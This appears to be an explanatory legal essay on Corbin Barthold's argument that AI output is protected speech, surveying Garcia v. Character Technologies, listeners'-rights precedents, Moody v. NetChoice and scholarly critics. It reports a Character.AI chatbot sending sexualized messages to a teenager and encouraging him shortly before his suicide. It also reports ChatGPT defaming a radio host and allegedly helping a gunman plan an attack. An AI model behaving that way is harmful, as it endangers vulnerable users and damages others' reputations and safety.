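# Corbin Barthold's argument that the First Amendment protects AI output

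## What does Barthold claim, and what dispute is he answering?

Corbin Barthold is an American lawyer who works on free speech and technology. Since 2025 he has argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, protects what large language models produce. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. AI output is the text, image or sound that a model produces for a user. Whether such output counts as speech is an open question in American law, and the answer affects families who sue over a chatbot's replies and legislators who want to regulate them.

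Barthold trained at Berkeley, became a partner at a litigation firm and then practised constitutional and antitrust law at the Washington Legal Foundation, according to NetChoice. When his main text on the subject appeared in March 2026, he was internet policy counsel at TechFreedom, which describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank on technology policy (TechFreedom 2026). By September 2026 he had become a senior litigation fellow at NetChoice, a trade association that goes to court over internet laws. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that worked on the same side as NetChoice, notes that NetChoice challenged Florida's social media law in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court case on which half of Barthold's argument depends. He is an advocate and his account of the law argues for one side, though he often admits in footnotes that a precedent is weaker than the main text suggests.

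In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) gives two grounds for protecting AI output under the First Amendment. The first is that the public has a right to receive information from any source and judge it for itself. The second is that AI firms exercise editorial control when they select training data, set the goals towards which they steer a model's behaviour, and build guardrails against unwanted outputs. He thinks either ground is enough, and he invites readers who dislike corporate speech to ignore the second. He does not claim rights for chatbots: "The machines don't have the speech rights; the people who use them do." He leaves only a little room for regulation.

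### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The paper opens with a line from a judge's order in a wrongful-death suit in a federal trial court in Florida: "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III exchanged intimate and sexualized messages for months with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk with fictional characters. The chatbot imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became increasingly isolated from reality, Payne (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *In lawsuit over teen's death*. In the last exchange, he asked what the chatbot would think if he could come home right now, and it replied, "Please do my sweet king." He then took his own life. Garcia sued Character Technologies, some of its developers and Google in October 2024, with claims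 that included negligence, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

Barthold disputes the reading of that last message. In the *So to Speak podcast transcript* of a July 2025 discussion hosted by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, he points out that when the boy had earlier mentioned suicide explicitly, the chatbot told him not to do it.

Character Technologies moved to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case at the outset even if everything Garcia alleged was true. The First Amendment restrains only the government, but a court exercises government power when it awards damages for speech, so a private defendant can invoke the amendment. According to a summary by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company argued that its chatbots produce expressive content that falls outside unprotected categories such as incitement and obscenity, and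 that all of Garcia's legal theories therefore failed. It also argued that a ruling for her would violate its users' right to receive speech. Courts had dismissed similar suits against media companies for decades.

Garcia replied that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center, her lawyers relied on an appeals court ruling that the owners of Blackie, a "talking" cat, could not claim free-speech rights on his behalf. The company's lawyers called that precedent "misplaced".

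By the judge's account, the company's defence relied on its users' right to receive content and did not press its own right to publish. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman finds this odd and suggests that the company may have wanted to remain able to deny being the publisher of its chatbot's words if someone sued it for defamation. He thinks it gave up some of its best arguments by doing so.

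Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead on May 21, 2025. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot with protected media, but Conway wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that it had not explained how they were alike. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an LLM does the deciding. (A concurrence is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result; it does not bind other courts.) As Christian Dobson Santiago (2026) observes in *The Listener's First Amendment*, the company could therefore assert its users' right to receive speech even though the court had not yet accepted that the output was speech.

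Conway also allowed the product liability claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions within it.

The order did not establish that AI output has no constitutional protection, though several reports read it that way. Conway put the words "at this stage" in the section heading, and she could have returned to the question at summary judgment, when a judge looks at evidence and not just allegations. An order by one trial judge also binds no other court. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, aptly called the ruling a "punt" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

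A higher court might have answered the question, but a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The trial judge must give permission, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that she may do so when a debatable legal issue controls the case and a quick answer might shorten it. The company asked for permission, and FIRE tried to file a supporting brief, but Conway refused to accept the brief.

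In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit while giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings contain no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. The same dispute has since arisen in suits against other defendants. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (October 2026) covers a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

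In March, Barthold wrote that Conway had "concluded" in her order that AI outputs might not be protected. A month later, in *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) changed the verb to "suggested", which is more accurate. His March paper does not mention her ruling that the company could assert its users' rights, though no other part of the order helps his argument more.

### What follows if AI output is speech

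Garcia would not automatically have lost if Conway had held that the output was speech. Lawyers distinguish coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to something, from whether the government may still restrict it. Most of Barthold's paper is about coverage, but he also goes through, in order, the tests that decide a case once a court finds coverage.

Courts ask whether a law is a prior restraint, meaning a rule or order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. They presume heavily against these. They also ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently according to its subject, message or viewpoint. A ban on chatbots discussing strikes would be content-based, but a limit on a data centre's energy use would not be, and Barthold accepts that states can regulate energy, cybersecurity and data practices. A content-based law must pass strict scrutiny,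 which means it survives only if it is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling government interest. Few laws pass, so it matters a great deal whether a law is classed as content-based. Laws that burden speech without regard to its content face a more lenient test, which Barthold's short refresher leaves out.

Courts apply separate rules to compelled speech, which is speech the government requires. They are skeptical when a state makes a company recite an ideological message or take sides on a contested issue. They give the state more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information, such as nutrition facts, at least where the notice relates to a commercial transaction, prevents deception and is not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this lighter test applies beyond advertising and sales. Barthold wants it limited to those areas, and he admits that the doctrine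 is murky.

The government may punish some categories of speech because of their content. One is incitement, which in the legal sense is speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Others include obscenity and defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Under the First Amendment, a public figure suing for defamation must also show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Dobson Santiago gives the example of ChatGPT falsely naming a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI because Walters could not meet the law's requirements. The judge did not exempt chatbots from defamation suits.

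Character Technologies had asked for much more than First Amendment coverage. It argued that output cannot give rise to liability for negligence or a defective product unless it fits an unprotected category. Barthold is more guarded, allowing in a footnote that some plaintiffs might overcome the First Amendment by proving that a chatbot affirmatively facilitated a suicide, though he wants the bar for proof to be high. He objects to plaintiffs who say that the First Amendment does not apply.

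### The argument from distrust of government

If AI output is not speech, none of these tests applies to it. The government could then forbid a chatbot to mention a subject, or dictate what it says, without justifying itself under the Free Speech Clause. Barthold illustrates this with a library in *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel of Soviet totalitarianism, where old books vanish from the shelves and new histories replace them. He writes that an LLM under state control would be such a library, except that officials could rewrite it "quickly, silently, and at scale". He cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under thirty, said they used AI to find information. On the July 2025 podcast, Ari Cohn of FIRE gave the plainer example of a law that bars AI models from mentioning the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

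Barthold expects readers to trust their own party with this power, so he asks them to "picture a government run not by your friends, but by your enemies".

Barthold warns conservatives that a progressive regulator could dictate what AI produces. In early 2024, Google's image generator, Gemini, produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google corrected it after an outcry. Barthold asks conservatives to imagine the law requiring the uncorrected version. He is also answering two conservatives, John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn, who argued in the journal *National Affairs* that free speech is a natural right of human beings and that courts were wrong to extend it to corporations. Barthold replies that a government not bound by that precedent could bully Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion page. In AI's favor, he argues that it weakens the influence of professional and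 artistic elites whom conservatives distrust, and that it could help parents teach at home by providing a tutor versed in mathematics and Aquinas.

Barthold tells liberals that they can support privacy, labour, environmental and antitrust rules for AI firms and still want protection for the models' output. He points out that LLMs help outsiders find obscure sources, write petitions and reach people across languages. But he thinks his best argument to liberals is the risk of leaving AI output unprotected: "Picture AI outputs controlled by Donald Trump." In July 2025 Trump signed an order requiring that LLMs used by the federal government be "neutral" and free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Barthold concedes that the order may be constitutional, since it concerns only the government's own tools, but he argues that without First Amendment protection a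 president could impose the same terms on everyone's.

The political argument gives a reason to want protection but doesn't prove that existing law provides it, as Barthold more or less says. He includes it because he believes that the public mood influences judges when they interpret a phrase as broad as "the freedom of speech", and that a panic over AI could sway them. Companies can slant answers too. On the podcast, Barthold replied to this concern that "the market worked" when Google backed down over Gemini.

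The fear of state control also supports a narrower rule than his. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, spoke alongside him at a congressional briefing in September 2026. In the transcript (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026), she calls official control over information and viewpoints probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area, but she also says that many of the things developers do to build a chatbot are not expressive. A court that agreed with her on both points would strike down a law dictating what chatbots say about Gaza and still let a state regulate much of their design.

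### From the podcast to the congressional briefing

Barthold has kept the same conclusion since 2025 but reordered his reasons. On the podcast he began with the people who build the systems, then turned to the listener's right. He said that nobody can set an algorithm running without some expressive input, and that the painter Jackson Pollock did not know where his paint would land either. He also argued that Garcia's tort suit was weak even apart from the First Amendment, because suicide has complex causes and the company had no special duty of care towards the boy.

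By March 2026, Barthold was putting listeners' rights first and calling them the strongest argument for protection. He had also moved the tort law into footnotes and added a long review of pending bills. In the April essay, he discusses the rights of AI firms only near the end, saying they "merit a word".

At the September briefing, Barthold, who was by then at NetChoice, listed three interests: the listener's right to receive information, the right to use tools of speech, and the firms' rights, which he said he brought up third "very deliberately". The second had been a side point in March, when he cited the Supreme Court's rejection of a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink to mock a bill from the same state, but in September he made it a separate ground. The new order suits a sceptical audience, since someone in Congress can accept the first two interests without any sympathy for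 AI companies.

Barthold finds the case for chatbots "pretty straightforward", but he agreed that matters get complicated with agents, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. In March he had conceded that an agent might operate so far from human input that nobody exercised editorial control, but he insisted that people would still have a right to read what agents write to one another. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who agreed with most of what he said at the briefing, asked how the First Amendment applies, if at all, when an agent buys someone the wrong airline tickets.

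## Do people have a right to receive words that no human wrote?

Barthold starts with the reader, who has rights even though a chatbot has none. The Supreme Court, he argues, has held many times that the First Amendment protects people who receive ideas as well as people who express them. He argues that AI output is information, and that a reader's interest in information does not depend on its source, since she can learn from it or reject it either way. A law that limits what a chatbot may produce therefore limits what she may read, and he concludes that she can object in her own right.

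Lawyers call this the right to receive information, or the listener's right. If Barthold's argument works, the Constitution protects AI output even when nobody is speaking. But the right is hard to extend to words that no human wrote, because people wrote, filmed or said the material in every case he lists.

### The cases on receiving information

The oldest case is *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943). Struthers, an Ohio steel town, made it a crime to ring doorbells to hand out leaflets. The mayor's court fined Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, $10 for delivering an invitation to a religious meeting to a householder who was more irritated than pleased by her visit. The city pointed out that many residents worked nights and slept by day, and that burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. The Supreme Court held that the city could punish callers who ignored a householder's wishes, but could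 not decide for every household. It wrote that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it".

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), readers sued over a 1962 federal law requiring the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the mail if he did not return the card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, ignored the card for an issue of the *Peking Review* and sued. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to request such material in writing, especially schoolteachers without tenure and anyone who needed a security clearance. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, the Court had never before struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment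 grounds.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) extended the right to cover material that has no protection in the marketplace. The Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films in his house. Barthold admits in a footnote that the opinion also rests on privacy at home. He thinks this changes little, since people should be free to use an LLM at home too.

*Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) extended the right to receive speech to plain facts such as prices. Virginia forbade pharmacists to advertise the prices of prescription drugs, and in Richmond 40 tablets of the same medicine could cost $2.59 in one shop and $6.00 in another. A drug retailer and one of its pharmacists had challenged the ban and lost, but a patient and two organisations with many patients among their members later sued and won. The Court held that if pharmacists had a right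 to advertise, customers had a right to receive the advertising and could sue to enforce it themselves.

In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), which concerned access to a whole medium, the Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites. Barthold calls the case strange and thinks a narrower ban might have survived, but he values it because the Court protected access to information even for people convicted of serious crimes. He also cites *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), about a school board that removed books from its libraries. He notes that only four justices joined the opinion recognising the students' right to receive ideas, which makes it a plurality opinion with less authority than a majority opinion.

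Barthold leaves *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) off his list. In that case, American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. The Court recognised their interest in his ideas but ruled for the government, and Barthold calls the case "a wash". He also omits *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), although he borrows its description of the public's right to receive ideas. There the Court upheld rules requiring broadcasters to give balanced coverage, on the grounds that airwaves were scarce. Barthold thinks this reasoning was wrong then and is weaker now. But *Red Lion* shows that officials can also use listeners' interests to justify regulation. A legislature could say that it was requiring balanced chatbots for their users' benefit. Barthold replies that the Court has since rejected attempts to restrict some voices to strengthen others.

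### The bookseller

Barthold says that under *Smith v. California* (1959), a state can't get around readers' rights by regulating only the company. Los Angeles made it a crime for a shop to stock an obscene book, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. Eleazer Smith got 30 days in jail over a pulp novel he had not read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction even though it assumed that the book was obscene. The Court reasoned that booksellers who faced jail over books they hadn't read would stock only those they had inspected. The bookseller's burden "would become the public's burden", because the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones.

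An AI firm is in a similar position, because its chatbots produce far more text than its staff could check. If the firm had to pay for every harmful sentence, it would probably make its chatbots refuse to discuss whole subjects, and users would lose harmless answers too.

But the ruling is narrower than Barthold's use of it. It concerned criminal punishment without any proof of knowledge, and the Court expressly left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate further. A negligence suit raises the different question of whether a company took reasonable care. The justices also assumed that the First Amendment protected most of the books in the shop. Under *Smith*, a burden on the supplier can violate readers' rights in protected material, but the case doesn't establish that a chatbot's answers are protected.

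Some people call a chatbot a product. Barthold replies that a book is a product too, and that it can carry a dangerous message or upset its reader without being defective. He contrasts a chatbot, which exists to produce language, with a coffee maker that happens to have a clock. *Smith* partly supports him, because the Court distinguished booksellers from food sellers, whom a state may hold liable even if they were careful. But the Court drew that distinction because the Constitution protects books, and the dispute here is over whether it also protects AI output.

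### The missing speaker

The most awkward sentence for Barthold is in *Virginia Pharmacy*: "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." His summary of the case omits it. The Court added that where a speaker exists, the protection covers the communication, its source and its recipients. The case had willing speakers, because Virginia had agreed that some pharmacies would advertise if they could. A footnote in the same opinion mentions an "independent right of the listener", which seems more favorable to him, but that right is to receive information that somebody "sought to" communicate. Neither passage settles the matter, because no justice in 1976 had reason to think about text without an author.

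Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing somebody's right to speak, but he replies that it has also treated hearing as good in itself. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, and the four quotations he offers give it thin support. One comes from a dissent in *Kleindienst*, the case he left off his list. Another comes from a plurality opinion, and a third from a concurrence in which Justice Antonin Scalia observed that the amendment refers to speech, not speakers. Only the fourth, a remark that facts are the starting point for much valuable speech, comes from a majority opinion.

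*Lamont* serves Barthold better. In a concurrence, Justice William Brennan noted that if the readers had relied on the senders' rights, they would have had to show that the First Amendment protects propaganda printed abroad for a foreign government. Brennan saw no need to decide that, because the readers were claiming a right of their own. He called the right to receive publications fundamental and said that only a compelling government interest could justify limiting it. That standard is close to the strict scrutiny Barthold wants, and the claim rested on readers' rights alone, so he could have made more of the concurrence. But Brennan spoke for three justices at most. The majority decided the case on the "narrow ground" that the addressee had to ask for his mail in writing. The *Peking Review* also had human writers and editors who wanted Americans to read it. *Lamont* shows that readers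 can win without proving that the sender has rights, but not that they can win when there is no sender.

At the September 2026 briefing, Barthold used the example of Aristotle, who died in Greece more than 2,000 years ago and has no First Amendment rights. "But I have a First Amendment right to read what Aristotle said," he told the audience, according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript. He said that several cases protect information that comes from speakers without rights, but he did not name the cases. The example is good support for the view that a reader can have a right even when the author has none. But Aristotle meant something by what he wrote, and a living publisher or teacher usually has a First Amendment right to pass it on. A text that nobody composed would be a closer match for a chatbot's output. In March, Barthold gave a nearer example, "scrawlings of unknown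 provenance", but a person presumably wrote those too.

### Salib's weaker right to listen

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything. The model has no rights. Its developers built it to be able to express almost any idea, including many that they have never considered or would reject, so its answers are no more their speech than a child's words are her parents'. The answers are not the user's speech either, because she asked for something she had not thought of herself. Salib adds that a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company cannot claim protection if none of them can.

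Salib thinks AI output is so much like speech that courts should treat it as the speech of someone without constitutional rights, such as a foreigner abroad. Despite his paper's title, the First Amendment would still apply, because Americans would have a right to listen, though a weak one. He takes this from *Kleindienst*, which involved a law that kept people out of the country for advocating communism. He argues that such a law would have faced strict scrutiny or worse if the speaker had been American, but the Court asked only whether the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. Salib would apply the same test to limits on AI output, partly because he fears that stricter tests would defeat safety laws.

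The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as an immigration case, and judges traditionally defer to the government on immigration. Salib replies with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government wanted to deport a foreign union organiser over his political views, and the Court gave him strong protection because he was already in the United States and had speech rights. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration, the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

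*Bridges* is a fair answer to Sunstein, but *Pell* is less useful, since judges also defer to prison officials. Neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* involved a ban on reading. *Lamont* did involve a restriction on reading, but Salib sets it aside in a footnote as a case about privacy and forcing dissidents to reveal themselves. The *Lamont* majority's concern for teachers and people with security clearances gives him some support. But eleven years later, in *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Court described *Lamont* as upholding citizens' right "to receive political publications sent from abroad", which is how Barthold reads it.

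In another footnote, Salib helps Barthold by accepting that the First Amendment protects receiving information even when no identifiable speaker is trying to supply it. He considers this protection even weaker, since the government may often restrict particular viewpoints if its reasons are not "narrowly partisan or political". A law against chatbots criticising the president would presumably fail that test. Barthold and Salib therefore disagree less about whether the First Amendment applies than about how good a reason the government needs. On the latter question, Barthold has no majority opinion to cite that applies strict scrutiny where only the listener had rights.

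### Intent and responsibility

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that AI output is not speech, so nobody has a First Amendment right to receive it. Speech, they say, requires a human who intends to convey something. The black armband that a student wore to protest against the Vietnam War was speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. In their view, a model has no intentions, and neither its developer nor its user can foresee its words. A city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds deep meaning in its shape. Nor does anyone have a constitutional right to hear a parrot or a smoke detector, because the First Amendment does not protect "the mere transmission of information".

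The examples show a weakness in Barthold's account. If only the effect on the reader matters, it is hard to see why the First Amendment would not also protect a smoke detector's alarm. But a chatbot can argue for or against a war, and a government that forbids it to do so is probably objecting to the ideas, unlike a city that clears away a rock.

Atkinson and colleagues also dismiss Sunstein's example of the government requiring a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to answer "Yes" when someone asks whether a certain viewpoint is correct. They can't see how a company could rig the toy to do that. But companies can steer chatbots, so the example works better for AI than for toys.

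Their conclusion is milder than their premises suggest. Because AI output affects what people go on to say, they would subject laws that limit it to a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. They would also protect anyone who used the output to communicate. Some of their supporting claims are out of date, including the claim that models cannot make significant innovations. The argument from intent doesn't depend on that claim, but their doubts about what AI could add to public debate are harder to defend without it.

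Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, object that nobody answers for words no human wrote. The First Amendment, they write, presumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. Its remedy for bad speech is more speech, which assumes that speech takes effort, and that assumption fails when a system can produce millions of tailored political messages an hour. They regard words that no person chose as a product, and would hold the company liable for them unless a human adopted the words as their own. They accuse companies of calling output speech when a state regulates it and disowning it when it does harm. In 2024, for example, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer service chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions.

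This is a serious charge against the companies, but it hardly applies to their users, who have disowned nothing. Lamont won his case even though American courts could not have jailed the editors of the *Peking Review* either. Stanger and Schneier write that the judge in *Garcia* accepted neither of Character Technologies' arguments, but they omit her ruling that the company could assert its users' rights. Their point about volume is harder to answer with precedents about leaflets and bookshops.

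### The right to use tools of speech

In September, Barthold added the argument that the user is the speaker, which avoids the problem of AI output having no speaker of its own. "A video camera is not a person," he said in the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy discussion, and neither is an LLM, but both are tools of speech. He relies on *Minneapolis Star* (1983), which concerned Minnesota's tax on ink and paper. By his account, the state insisted it was regulating only the newspaper's materials, but the Court treated the tax as an attempt to suppress expression.

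The comparison with a newspaper's ink works well for someone who uses a chatbot to draft a petition, because the petition is hers. It works less well for someone who asks about a rash and keeps the answer to herself, because she is using the chatbot as a source, whereas the newspaper's journalists had written the words that the ink printed. Atkinson and colleagues make a similar objection to the comparison with a camera, because a person holding a camera knows that it will record what she points it at, while a person typing a prompt does not know what will come back. They add that nobody has a right to the best possible tool. A sculptor might get striking results by firing a machine gun at marble, but that gives her no unrestricted right to the gun.

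Salib accepts the comparison with paper and ink but draws a different conclusion. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate AI as a tool for speech, which would require a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, a law reasonably tailored to that interest, and ample other ways for people to communicate. He says Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already proposed full protection for AI output as a tool for speaking, like the protection for the internet and social media.

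Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's 2023 essay anticipates all three interests that Barthold listed at the briefing. Salib reports that, besides making the point about tools, they argued that output is often its creators' speech, and he counts them among the scholars who had invoked listeners' rights. He also includes Toni Massaro and Helen Norton in that group. They wrote in 2016 that nothing in existing law ruled out rights for sufficiently complex AIs themselves, but Barthold does not make that claim. In 2021 Lawrence Lessig saw "plenty of authority for protecting speech regardless of its source", but he thought this was a reason to rethink the doctrine. Character Technologies' lawyers argued in January 2025 that AI output involves the public's rights whether or not any speaker has them, and Barthold quotes their filing with approval.

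Barthold's contribution is mostly in how he combines these pieces. He puts the reader ahead of the company, uses *Smith* to treat a burden on the company as a burden on the reader, and applies the result to the 2026 bills. Salib complained in 2024 that no earlier scholar had worked out how much protection remains when only the listener has rights, and Barthold has not done so either.

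## Are training and design choices protected editorial decisions?

Barthold's second ground for protection is that AI output is the company's own expression. This avoids the problem of the missing speaker, because the company has First Amendment rights. He relies on the right to editorial control, which is the freedom to select, exclude and arrange material in a larger expressive product. Newspapers, cable operators and parade organisers have this right. He argues that AI firms have it too, because they decide what goes into a model and how it behaves.

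### What the Court decided in Moody

His main authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove, label or demote users' posts. The Texas law barred platforms from doing so based on the viewpoint a post expressed. NetChoice and another trade association sued. One appeals court ruled mostly for the platforms, and another ruled for Texas.

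The Supreme Court vacated, or cancelled, both rulings and sent the cases back. All nine justices agreed on this result. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than its use against a particular company. To win one under the First Amendment, a challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Nobody had made that comparison. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage and paid little attention to direct messages or to whether the laws also covered companies like Uber and Etsy.

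Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, explained why Texas would probably lose over those two feeds. She wrote that someone who compiles other people's speech into a product of their own is also speaking, and that a state may not alter that product to get a better balance of views. This was true even though the platforms carry most of what users post, because they still had written standards and enforced them. In one quarter of 2021, for example, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed.

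Kagan also set limits in two footnotes. In one, she wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", regardless of any content standards the platform has. In the other, she noted that an organisation may express itself in one activity but not in another. For example, a law school does not speak when it hosts job interviews, although a rule about its classes would have to be analysed differently.

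Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, called everything beyond the ruling on facial challenges "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks the court did not need to make to decide the case. Barthold admits in a footnote that the discussion of feeds was not strictly necessary, but he says it was "no offhand aside", because a majority joined it to guide the lower courts. That is a fair description, though he doesn't mention how narrow the majority was. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted the general principles but did not join the part that applied them to the feeds. That part had five votes, including Justice Barrett's.

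### From feeds to chatbots

Barthold starts with the training data when he extends his argument to AI. A model learns which words tend to follow which others, so its answers tend to reproduce the mix of views in its training text. A company influences those views by choosing the text. Barthold also treats the model's goals and guardrails as editorial choices, along with reinforcement learning, in which the company rewards some answers over others.

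The clearest example comes from a brief in *Garcia* by the digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A company can tell the people who rate a model's answers to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change or answers that deny it. A law that dictated this choice would interfere with the company's viewpoint about as directly as Texas interfered with Facebook's.

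Barthold's example is Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. He argues that people were angry because they saw opinions in the pictures and knew that Google controlled them. The episode shows that a company can tilt a model's output across many subjects at once. But Google paused the feature over what a Reuters headline called "inaccuracies", which suggests that nobody there had wanted those particular pictures. This does not defeat the example, because a newspaper's mistakes are still its speech. The comparison is imperfect, though, since a person at the newspaper wrote the mistaken sentence.

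At the September 2026 briefing, Barthold also cited choices about a chatbot's manner, including whether it has a sense of humour and how strongly it pushes back when a user seems wrong, according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript. Some people had complained that models were too agreeable, and he called deciding how agreeable to make them "an expressive decision". Humour is a good example because a magazine's tone is part of what it expresses. Agreeableness is a harder case because a chatbot that told each user whatever she wanted to hear would resemble the feeds that Kagan left out of her ruling, while a company that made its chatbot argue back would be applying a standard of its own.

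Barthold's use of *Moody* also obscures a difference between feeds and chatbots. Kagan wrote that deciding on "the third-party speech" to include in a compilation is expressive. Barthold quotes most of that sentence but replaces those words with "what material", which he leaves outside the quotation marks. Unlike a feed, which passes on third parties' posts, a chatbot generates new text. He can fairly answer that Kagan had just said that editing counts as speech whether or not the content comes from third parties. But a newspaper's own staff write the content it does not get from third parties.

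### Justice Barrett's question

Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full and wrote separately about algorithms. She wrote that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and create an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment protects their decision. This is true even if nobody checks the deletions, because the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. She then asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", ask it to remove "hateful" content, and an LLM works out what is hateful. She left the question open, but said that technology may weaken the connection between what a platform does and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

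Calvert (2024), in *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett*, took this as a hint that an LLM's decisions might be too distant from human ones to deserve protection. *Making Sense of Justice Barrett's NetChoice Concurrence*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, complained of "random questions" about technologies that nobody in the case was defending.

Barrett was discussing AI that removes other people's posts, but her distinction is also useful for chatbots, which compose their own text. If a company rewards one view of climate change during training, it has chosen that view, and the model carries out the choice. But a company that trains its model to be helpful has not decided what the model should tell someone about a quarrel with her landlord.

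### The parade, the paint and the photograph

Barthold thinks it is wrong and unworkable to protect AI output only when a human choice lies behind it. To show that it is wrong, he relies on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade let in almost everyone but refused a gay and lesbian group, and Massachusetts tried to make them admit it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the organisers, holding that they had not lost their rights by being lenient or by having no single message. Barthold concludes that they would have had the same protection if they had excluded nobody, and that the same is true of an AI company that lets users guide its chatbot.

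The parade organisers in *Hurley* won because they had decided to keep out a message they disliked. Barthold is probably right that a parade open to everyone would still be expressive, but its organisers would have had a weaker objection to an order to admit one more group. In *Moody*, Kagan wrote that an order to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter or disrupt the carrier's own expression. *Hurley* therefore gives better support to a company's refusals, such as a guardrail against racist jokes, than to whatever its chatbot says when no guardrail applies.

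The comparison with Jackson Pollock's paint has more support than Barthold gives it. In *Hurley*, the Court said the First Amendment unquestionably protects Pollock's painting. But it used the example to show that art can be protected without a clear message, not that it can be protected without anyone in control. Pollock could also look at a canvas before showing it to anyone, whereas an AI company doesn't normally read an answer before the user does.

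Barthold adds that nobody knows every view in a library. But a librarian can open any book before she lends it, while a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. A book's author also usually had rights that do not depend on the librarian's.

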